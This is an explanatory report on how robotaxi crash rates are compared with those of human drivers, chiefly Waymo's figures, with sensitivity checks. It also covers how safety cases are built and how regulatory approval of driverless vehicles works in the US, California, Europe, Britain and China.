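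NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the police-reported injury rate for human drivers has to be divided by about 0.68 to include them. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries. It doesn't make it for airbag deployments either, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported.

The last adjustment is for where in a city the fleet drives. In a hypothetical city, human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is three. If a robotaxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles downtown, its benchmark should be five. Waymo makes this adjustment for small areas of each city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

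### From counts to a percentage

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June 2026 and had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, or about 0.67 per million miles. The benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million miles.

Expected crashes: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,024

Reduction: 1 − 183 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 82%

A count of 183 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. The exact Poisson 95% interval is 157 to 212. Dividing both ends by 1,024 gives a reduction of 79% to 85%. Waymo's formula also allows for chance in the human count, but this makes little difference.

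This interval accounts only for chance. If the benchmark is too high, the whole interval is shifted, and more driving will not correct the error.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes, and the intervals come from the same calculation as above.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
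|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The serious-injury count could still rise as police reports come in. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

The results also vary by city.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes |
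|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 77% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 77% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 90% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 92% |

The type of crash matters even more.

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
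| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This is probably because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

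Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the federal crash reports of all automated-driving companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes involving automated cars with no driver on board, the automated car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human-driven vehicles, the ratio is one to one.

If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car in about 78 of them. Human drivers would have been hit in about 85, half of the expected 169. The figures for airbag crashes, which need no reporting correction, are similar, at about 30 against 28. Waymo's cars therefore seem to be hit from behind about as often as other cars and to hit others far less often. If abrupt braking caused many of these crashes, Waymo's cars should be hit more often than human drivers are.

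### Earlier studies and outside checks

Waymo's first large comparison covered 7.1 million miles. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 85% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. They advised caution about crashes with only property damage, because the number of these crashes that human drivers have is so uncertain. Jang gives the reduction in injury crashes as 80%.

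The same group's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than that of human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% after almost five times as many miles. The study found no crash type in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers, although a moderate increase in rare types could have gone undetected.

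Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the party they hold responsible. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Liability claims leave out many crashes in which another driver was plainly to blame, so they come closer to measuring the harm a car is responsible for. The claims data support the other results but are not fully independent, because Waymo took part in the study.

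IIHS, the insurers' research group, did its own analysis, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and excluded incidents that happened off public roads or without the automation engaged. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, for example, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

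Only 22% of the crashes met this test. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

IIHS's results vary more by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. Waymo says that California police records leave out many crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. This may explain part of the San Francisco result, but Los Angeles is also in California and had a much larger reduction. Each city's figure is also imprecise because the 64 crashes are divided among four cities.

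### Testing the 82%

Without the 32% correction for unreported crashes, human drivers would be expected to have 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's estimated reduction would fall to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that the correction has no proper confidence interval and may not fit every city, but argues that some correction is fairer than none because its own reports include nearly every injury. Dropping the correction entirely understates the reduction, so uncertainty about it could lower the estimate by at most eight percentage points.

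San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. The human benchmark there is 3.4 times Phoenix's, while Waymo's own crash rate is only 1.2 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Automation may prevent the types of crash that make dense cities dangerous, or the San Francisco benchmark may be too high. Waymo defends local benchmarks because crash rates vary from place to place. That is reasonable, but it means each city's percentage reduction depends as much on the local human drivers as on Waymo. If Phoenix's benchmark were applied everywhere, the overall reduction would still be 65%.

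The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to analyse separately. This doesn't weaken the result for surface streets, but the comparison can't show that the cars are safe on freeways, where California's DMV has banned them.

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 44% of those with an occupied automated car injured somebody, compared with 14% when the car was empty and 28% overall. If all of Waymo's crashes had the injury rate of the occupied cars, its injury crashes would rise from 183 to about 285, and the reduction compared with human drivers would be 72%.

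Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The second point is stronger. Crashes in which an airbag deploys are down by the same 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the benefit.

Waymo's cars are newer than average, and new cars have better brakes and crash-avoidance features. Swiss Re therefore also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's reductions in claims were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, each two percentage points smaller than in the comparison with all cars. This implies that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than all cars. Lowering the injury benchmark by that much gives a reduction of 78%.

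**Sober, attentive drivers.** The benchmark is the average driver rather than a sober, attentive one. Waymo says that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It uses simulation to compare its software with models of attentive drivers, and in June 2026 it published another such model with researchers at TU Delft, according to BriefsFinance's *Waymo Built A New Model To Compare Its Robotaxis To Humans* (2026).

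To match Waymo, a sober, attentive driver would have to avoid 82% of the injury crashes that average drivers have, including many that somebody else causes. That seems unlikely, but this is a judgement rather than a measured result. The objection matters most in Britain, where the legal standard is a careful and competent driver.

**Pooled software.** Waymo's case for pooling its releases is mainly statistical, but a pooled result could hide a recent decline.

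Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes over more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, and the figure was still 82% in June. If both figures are correct, the reduction over the latest 50 million miles was roughly 80% to 85%.

A longer comparison also found that Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers. By the end of 2024, its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco had been in 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the 78 expected of human drivers, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The reduction is about 81% in the rest of Waymo's record, most of which is more recent.

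The fleet as a whole shows no sign of getting worse, but a bad software release could still go unnoticed. If a release doubled the injury rate for two weeks before Waymo withdrew it, the fleet would have about five extra injury crashes in a quarter that normally has about 34, a difference that chance often produces.

In the studies it writes, Waymo chooses the methods, supplies the mileage and reviews its own crash videos. It replies that the law requires the crash reports, anyone can download the data, and the methods have passed peer review. IIHS's similar result for injuries is better evidence than any of these, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage. The injury result would disappear only if the true mileage were less than 50 million miles instead of 271 million, which would be a very large fraud.

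Some of Waymo's changes to its methods favor the company and others do not. In 2024 it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which could only raise its own total. In 2025 it removed the police-reported comparison from its website, though the data can still be downloaded. Problems with California police records are a sound reason for the removal, but the website now shows only the outcomes in which Waymo does best.

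Several of these objections can apply at once, so the adjustments need to be combined.

| Assumptions about injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| No reporting correction, newer human-driven cars, every robotaxi occupied | 557 | 285 | 49% |
| The same, with Phoenix's benchmark in every city | 288 | 285 | 1% |

The last row shows that the injury result depends on the benchmark more than its narrow interval suggests. The row is too pessimistic, though, because San Francisco's streets are surely more dangerous per mile than Phoenix's and some human crashes certainly go unreported.

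Airbag crashes are a more reliable measure because they need no reporting correction and aren't affected by empty seats. If the benchmark for Los Angeles, the lowest of any city, were applied everywhere and cut by another 20% to account for newer cars, human drivers would still be expected to have about 267 airbag crashes. Waymo's cars had 80, which is 70% fewer. It is hard to think of a plausible benchmark that would make Waymo's cars no better than average human drivers on surface streets.

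### Companies that don't publish their mileage

Most crash rate comparisons with human drivers are possible only for Waymo. The federal order requires companies to report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drove or whether a human was driving during those miles. IIHS says Waymo voluntarily provides its driverless mileage and other companies do not.

IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Its Waymo figures imply a human rate of about four such crashes per million miles. Zoox's crash rate would be two and a half times the human rate if its cars had driven one million miles, but 75% below it if they had driven ten million.

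*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) made an early comparison of crash rates in San Francisco, using mileage reported to California's Public Utilities Commission. The driverless samples were small, with about one million miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. The paper found that Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo, and that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human ride-hail drivers.

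Researchers can compare the circumstances of crashes even without mileage data. As Jang describes, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most situations, but crashes were 5.25 times as likely for them as for human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely while turning.

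That could point to a weakness in low light, but the data can't establish it. They combine driverless cars with cars supervised by a human, so the fault might lie with the software, the supervisor or both. Crash records alone also can't distinguish a higher risk at dusk from more driving at dusk.

Jang's newer study addresses the first problem by limiting its main comparison to cars without a driver on board, and it finds a different pattern for turns. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also less common. Both findings agree with Waymo's results by crash type, although the one about turns depends on how a language model classified the companies' crash descriptions.

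A type of crash can make up a low share of a fleet's crashes without having a low rate. If a fleet's rear-end crashes double, turning crashes will make up a smaller share of its total even if they happen as often as before.

The federal reports have other traps for anyone who uses them.

- **Duplicates.** Jang started with 3,773 filings and ended up with 2,668 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged.
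- **Driverless operation.** Waymo enters "None" as the driver of an empty car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "None" in the 2021 to 2024 reports finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.
- **Towing.** In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, so a tow says little about the damage.
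- **Missing details.** Nearly half of the crashes for which a company named a police agency had descriptions that never mentioned the police.

IIHS concludes that the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. The simplest improvement would be to require each company to report its monthly miles by city and road type, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones.

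### Tesla's claims

Tesla also says that its technology is safer than human drivers, the Los Angeles Times reports. The company publishes the distance its customers drive between crashes with driver assistance on, next to an average for American drivers. These figures should be checked in the same ways as Waymo's. They also cover only driving supervised by a human, so they don't measure how the software would perform alone.

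If owners use the system mostly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, it will look safer than driving in general even if it has no effect on safety. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and Swiss Re's results suggest that this alone could account for a fifth fewer bodily-injury claims.

The definition of a crash can matter more than either. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 1.06 crashes per million miles that set off an airbag in their own vehicle. Vehicles across the United States are in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. If a carmaker compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes, its cars would seem 68% safer than human drivers even if they crashed just as often.

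A better study would follow the same owners on the same types of road, with the software on and off, and count the same outcome in both cases.

Tesla's robotaxis need a separate comparison. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, one day after its launch in Austin, but that doesn't show how often the cars crash.

Tesla could make its case with far fewer miles than Waymo has driven. If its robotaxis really cause 80% fewer injuries than average, about 8 million driverless miles would probably be enough to show it, provided the company published the data.

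## Assembling the safety case and deciding on permission

A company applying to run its first driverless service has no crash record like Waymo's. It has results from perception tests, simulations, track runs and supervised miles, and none of these shows by itself that the car is safe enough. A safety case combines them into a single argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### An example: yielding to pedestrians at night

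A hypothetical robotaxi drives on lit city streets at up to 50 km/h. Its developer wants to show that the car yields to pedestrians at night, which it defines as hitting at most one person per 10 million night miles. In road tests, someone entered the car's path about once every 10,000 night miles, so to meet this target the car can fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters, or 10 in 10,000. The developer allocates 5 of these 10 failures to perception, 3 to prediction and planning, and 1 to the brakes, and keeps 1 in reserve.

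| Sub-claim | Main evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception confirms the person at least 38 metres away, with at most 5 failures in 10,000 encounters | 6,000 recorded night encounters, each with a different person, and no failures | Very few of the people were children |
| The software then predicts the person's path and brakes, with at most 3 failures in 10,000 | 10,000 simulated encounters without a failure, some of them repeated on a track | Real people step out faster than the simulated ones |
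| The brakes stop the car within 24 metres on a wet road, with at most 1 failure in 10,000 | Track tests on worn tyres, and failure records for the parts | A supplier has since changed a part |
| Someone enters the car's path at most once every 10,000 night miles | Supervised road tests | The test routes avoided streets with bars |
| The parts work together on real streets | Supervised miles with every takeover replayed, then driverless miles | Safety drivers stepped in too early to show what the car would have done |

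The 6,000 and 10,000 encounters come from dividing three by the allowed failure rate, as in the mileage formula. Adding the allowances doesn't understate the total failure rate even if rain causes several parts to fail together, because overlapping failures can only lower the total. Multiplying failure rates, as developers do for redundant sensors, can understate the risk if the sensors fail together.

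Each type of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. The perception tests use real images, but the car can't react to them. In simulation the car can react, but the people are simulated. Track tests add real brakes and tyres, but use dummies in place of pedestrians. On the road everything is real, but 50,000 night miles would include only about five people entering the car's path.

A driverless fleet covering 500,000 night miles a week would have 50 such encounters a week. It would need 60 weeks without a failure to confirm the one-in-1,000 limit directly, so at launch the developer has to rely on the separate sub-claims.

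Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would defeat a claim. Some contradict the claim outright, such as a recording of the car failing to yield. Others weaken the evidence. Suppose a reviewer finds that only 120 of the 6,000 recorded people were children. Detecting all 120 shows only that the car misses fewer than about 2.5% of children, which is 50 times the allowed rate. The developer could record more children, or keep the cars off the streets at night until it has. Limiting the cars to 30 km/h would reduce the required detection distance from 38 metres to about 18. That would probably prevent many failures, but the developer would still need recordings of more children to show it.

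The hardest defeater to find is a sub-claim missing from the table. Every sub-claim listed could be true, and the car could still run over someone lying in the road after being hit by another vehicle, as happened in San Francisco in 2023. A remote assistant could also wrongly tell a waiting car to go. Test results don't reveal missing sub-claims, so someone has to look for them.

### UL 4600 and its warning indicators

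UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should contain. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. Developers have to state their claims, the evidence for each, and the reasoning that connects them. They also have to work through long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and either deal with each item or explain why it doesn't apply. The lists help developers find hazards they have overlooked, but only those that someone has already listed. An independent assessor then reviews the case.

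The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which continue to test the safety case after release. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim or assumption, with a threshold beyond which the developer must conclude that the claim may be false. Miles per disengagement would be a poor indicator because it can fall while every claim still holds.

For the invented fleet, with 50 encounters a week, two indicators might look like this.

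| Claim or assumption | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters the car's path once every 10,000 night miles | Encounters per week | 75 |
| Perception is late in at most 5 encounters in 10,000 | People first confirmed less than 38 metres away | 2 in four weeks |

If the assumption about encounters is correct, there is less than a 0.1% chance of 75 encounters in one week. If the perception claim is correct, there is only about a 0.5% chance of two late detections in four weeks. The car may have avoided both people, so the developer can learn that the claim is probably false before anyone is hurt. Staff have to check samples of the raw recordings, because the software can't log a late detection for a person it never detected. The developer should also decide in advance how to respond when the fleet reaches a threshold, for example by automatically limiting speed at night, because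 pausing a service becomes harder once customers depend on it.

### Waymo and Aurora

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company reviews its evidence before each new stage of testing or service. After approval, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the measures the decision relied on.

Waymo has since published a broader framework, which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo defines hazards and acceptance criteria separately for the system's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It treats safety before release as a prediction, and confidence in that prediction should grow as the fleet drives. It uses a "Case Credibility Assessment" to check whether the safety case's argument is reasonable and its evidence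 trustworthy.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle drives proficiently, that it fails safely, that the company keeps improving it, that it withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Each divides into narrower claims. Aurora completed a version of the case for one freight route, between Dallas and Houston, before starting driverless runs there in 2025.

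A safety case for one route is easier to complete than one for a city, because the company can survey every ramp and junction. Before the launch, Aurora reported its progress as a weighted percentage of the work completed on its claims. The percentage is useful for planning, but a case that is 98% complete may still lack its most important evidence.

Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, so readers can more easily see which claim a fault would invalidate. Waymo's published crash data helps them check whether its cars are safe in service. Neither company publishes enough evidence for an outsider to redo the assessment, so a regulator needs access to the full argument and the data.

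### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, and they can easily collect evidence for a conclusion they already believe. This happened with the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the safety case should have identified the hazard. The people preparing it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

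The usual remedy for bias in a safety case is to have a separate team try to refute its claims and to keep every unanswered doubt in the document. This works only if the team can delay a release. Without a safety case, though, developers would still make the same biased judgement and would write down less of it for others to challenge.

**Undisclosed evidence** makes such a challenge harder. The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, is public, so outsiders can see that its team applied a looser limit than it had written down. A commercial company could make the same change without anyone outside noticing. The California DMV requires companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but not to submit all the evidence, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous".

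Companies have real trade secrets in their software and test methods, which is a fair reason not to demand everything at once. But a regulator can ask for the raw evidence behind a random sample of claims. If one claim in 20 has faulty evidence, checking 60 claims gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. Companies could also publish their claims, limits and results without publishing any code.

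A reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to fail a client. Such a reviewer is still better than none, since reviewers have reputations to protect and may know more about the technology than the regulator's staff. A regulator can reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the reviewer and having the developer pay. California's DMV can consult outside experts itself. According to Inside Global Tech, Covington's blog, companies and others raised concerns about confidentiality when the DMV proposed this, and the agency promised to address them in the experts' contracts.

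### Federal certification and the Cybercab

A car maker in the United States can sell a new model without a safety case or federal permission. It certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, but not how well software drives. NHTSA can investigate and force a recall, but it can't require approval before launch, as its former acting head Ann Carlson told Insurance Journal in 2025.

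Tesla tested the limits of this system on 3 September 2026, when it began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It put dozens on the streets that day, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles to find out how far Tesla's certification relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to the car (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

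The brake standard is the most obvious problem, because it requires a foot control. On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, which the company had to answer under oath. The requests also cover mirrors, turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns, and whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls that it later removed (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Removing required safety equipment after certification could break a separate rule.

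Tesla asked NHTSA for eight more weeks to respond about the Cybercab's safety, got about four, and answered by the new deadline of 30 October. It marked the whole response confidential, though NHTSA's chief counsel can require a public version. The only substantial document still public is a 30-page guide for emergency crews, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. In early November, NHTSA had not said whether the car broke any standard. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, citing Reuters, reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety saw no reasonable interpretation under which it could comply.

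NHTSA can fine Tesla $27,874 per violation per day for missing, incomplete or false answers, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*. If each of the 21 requests counted as a separate violation, the fines for ignoring them all would reach the maximum in about eight months.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tried the same approach in 2022, when it certified its own vehicle, which had no human controls. NHTSA questioned the certification, and the dispute lasted about two years before Zoox changed course, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In July 2026, Zoox received a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, Centrum.cz reports. In return, it had to remove or cover its statements that the vehicles fully complied, and it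 may deploy no more than 2,500 a year, a limit that Tesla does not face under its certification.

Whether the Cybercab meets equipment standards is a separate question from whether it drives safely. A compliant car could still fail to yield to pedestrians at night, and a car without a brake pedal could drive very well. NHTSA is working on eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors. If it drops the foot brake requirement, the dispute over the Cybercab's compliance could largely disappear without anyone having examined the software.

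NHTSA can examine driving behaviour as a possible safety defect. In October 2026 it began considering a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones. The petition is based on three videos and four incidents, with no reported crashes. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*, the agency is expected to decide whether to investigate by about 21 January 2027. NHTSA can therefore act before anyone is hurt, but only after the cars are on the road and someone has noticed a problem.

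The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2026, would change the system by requiring safety cases and raising the limit on exempted vehicles from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. Inside Global Tech's midyear review, *Product Safety, Investigations, and Recalls*, describes "legislative momentum", but Congress had not raised the limit by September.

### What California's test miles can prove

In addition to the federal system, California requires separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and commercial service. Its April 2026 rules require 50,000 miles at each test stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Testing for 50,000 driverless miles is likely to reveal frequent faults. A fault that occurs every 10,000 miles on average has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in that distance, while one that occurs every 500,000 miles has about a 10% chance.

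Completing 50,000 driverless miles proves very little about a fleet's crash rate. At the average American rate of one police-reported crash every 300,000 miles, a fleet would have about an 85% chance of driving that far without a crash. A fleet that crashed five times as often would still have a 43% chance. Even the 500,000 driverless miles for trucks are too few, since a fleet with the average crash rate would have a 19% chance of completing them without a crash. Trucks on freeways would also need their own benchmark crash rate.

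The miles provide even less evidence about specific dangers. If the hypothetical robotaxi drives a quarter of its 50,000 driverless miles at night, it will encounter about one person entering its path in those miles. The California DMV requires companies to test throughout the intended operating domain, but that doesn't produce many examples of each hazard.

The minimum mileage is a reasonable screen, as long as nobody treats it as proof of safety. Most of the argument must come from the safety case, which has to address conventional malfunctions, hazards that arise without one, AI, cybersecurity and operations. The California DMV's draft rules of January 2026 listed 14 topics, including maintenance, misuse by passengers, and the average and longest communication delays in remote assistance. The DMV lets companies choose their standards and methods because it recognises no single standard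 for these systems. Its reviewers must then decide whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough, which takes more expertise than counting miles.

A company that wants to change certain conditions of its permit, such as the level of automation or the days of operation, needs an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, another 25,000 test miles. When the change is a move onto unfamiliar roads, this gives the DMV another chance to find a problem before it affects passengers.

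The DMV can now restrict a fleet after release without taking it off the road entirely. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet in August 2023 because its only formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company's other service continue.

Police notices of traffic violations are a weaker tool because the rules specify no penalty and don't require officers to send the DMV a copy. If the manufacturer doesn't pass a notice on, the DMV may never learn of it. Letting officers file a copy directly with the DMV would be a simple fix for this.

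The rules may also change. Inside Global Tech reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge them in court and that federal politicians have promised to override them. Requirements for particular equipment, such as a visual indicator that the automated system is engaged, may conflict with federal law.

### Approval before sale in Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, a maker needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. An authority in one member state examines the type, and its approval is valid across the Union. Centrum.cz points out that Tesla's American certificate would therefore be useless in the Czech Republic.

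A 2022 EU regulation for fully automated vehicles requires the maker to submit its safety concept and safety management for assessment, and the approval authority can test the vehicle on a track and on public roads. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of each type a year. Member states still decide where such vehicles may operate. The maker normally pays the testing organisation, but the authority appoints that organisation and makes the final decision on approval.

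The global rules that the United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 would extend this approach. Countries that recognise each other's approvals under a 1958 agreement, including Britain and EU members, can apply the rules as a UN regulation. These regulations normally take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one was due no earlier than the start of 2027. The United States and China belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which each country considers adopting the agreed rules into its own law and can keep its own method of enforcement. The United States could therefore keep its system of self-certification.

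**Britain** passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but most of the system set out in the Act was not yet operating in 2026. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots beginning earlier. In June 2026 it was still consulting on the safety principles.

Under the Act, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a service with nobody able to take over also needs a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime for these companies to give false safety information or, in certain circumstances, to withhold safety information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences could help in a case like Cruise's, where the company failed to point out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

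China also requires permission first, but national and local governments share responsibility for granting it. Four national bodies launched a pilot scheme in November 2023 for cars at Levels 3 and 4. The industry ministry approved the first two models, both Level 3, in December 2025. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Robotaxis have developed mainly under local rules, such as Shenzhen's from 2022 and Beijing's from 2025, under which companies progress from road tests to trial services and then to commercial operation. Small areas and low speeds limit the harm from a mistake, but a car that performs well in one city may not perform as well in another.

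### Which faults each system would catch

The table gives a judgement of when each system would probably catch four kinds of problem. The entries for Europe and Britain assume that the new rules are fully in force and that authorities use their powers.

| System | Equipment that breaks a standard | Car often fails to yield at night | Car very rarely fails to yield | Update introduces a new fault |
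|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | After launch | After launch | After launch | After release |
| California | Mostly left to federal law | Usually during supervised tests | After launch | Usually after release |
| EU and UN approval | Before sale | Before sale, if the tests include it | After launch | Before release, if the update triggers a review that finds it |
| Britain | Before authorisation | Before authorisation, if the tests include it | After launch | Usually after release |
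| China | Before approval | During approval or local trials | After launch | Usually after release |

Prior approval has a clear advantage for problems that an examiner can find in a few weeks, such as illegal equipment or an obvious driving fault. It also lets an authority refuse an incomplete safety case. American federal law doesn't require prior approval, so passengers were already riding in the Cybercab when NHTSA asked Tesla to explain its certification. California's permits fill much of this gap for obvious driving faults, but a company can launch in a state that doesn't require a similar permit.

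No system can reliably find a fault that appears once in several million miles before the fleet has driven that far. Prior approval can also create false confidence if officials treat the certificate as the end of their work. Waymo's own tests did not reveal the school bus fault in its 2025 update, and an authority reviewing the same tests would probably have missed it too, unless it had asked about cars already stopped for a bus.

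For such faults, it matters how soon someone notices and how quickly the authority can act. California's power to restrict part of a service helps, as would Britain's planned penalties for withholding information. UL 4600's indicators could give an earlier warning than either, but only if the regulator sees them. A permit could require the company to report any breach of a threshold within 24 hours and to apply a restriction agreed in advance. A night-time speed limit, for example, could then take effect before engineers and officials agree on the cause.
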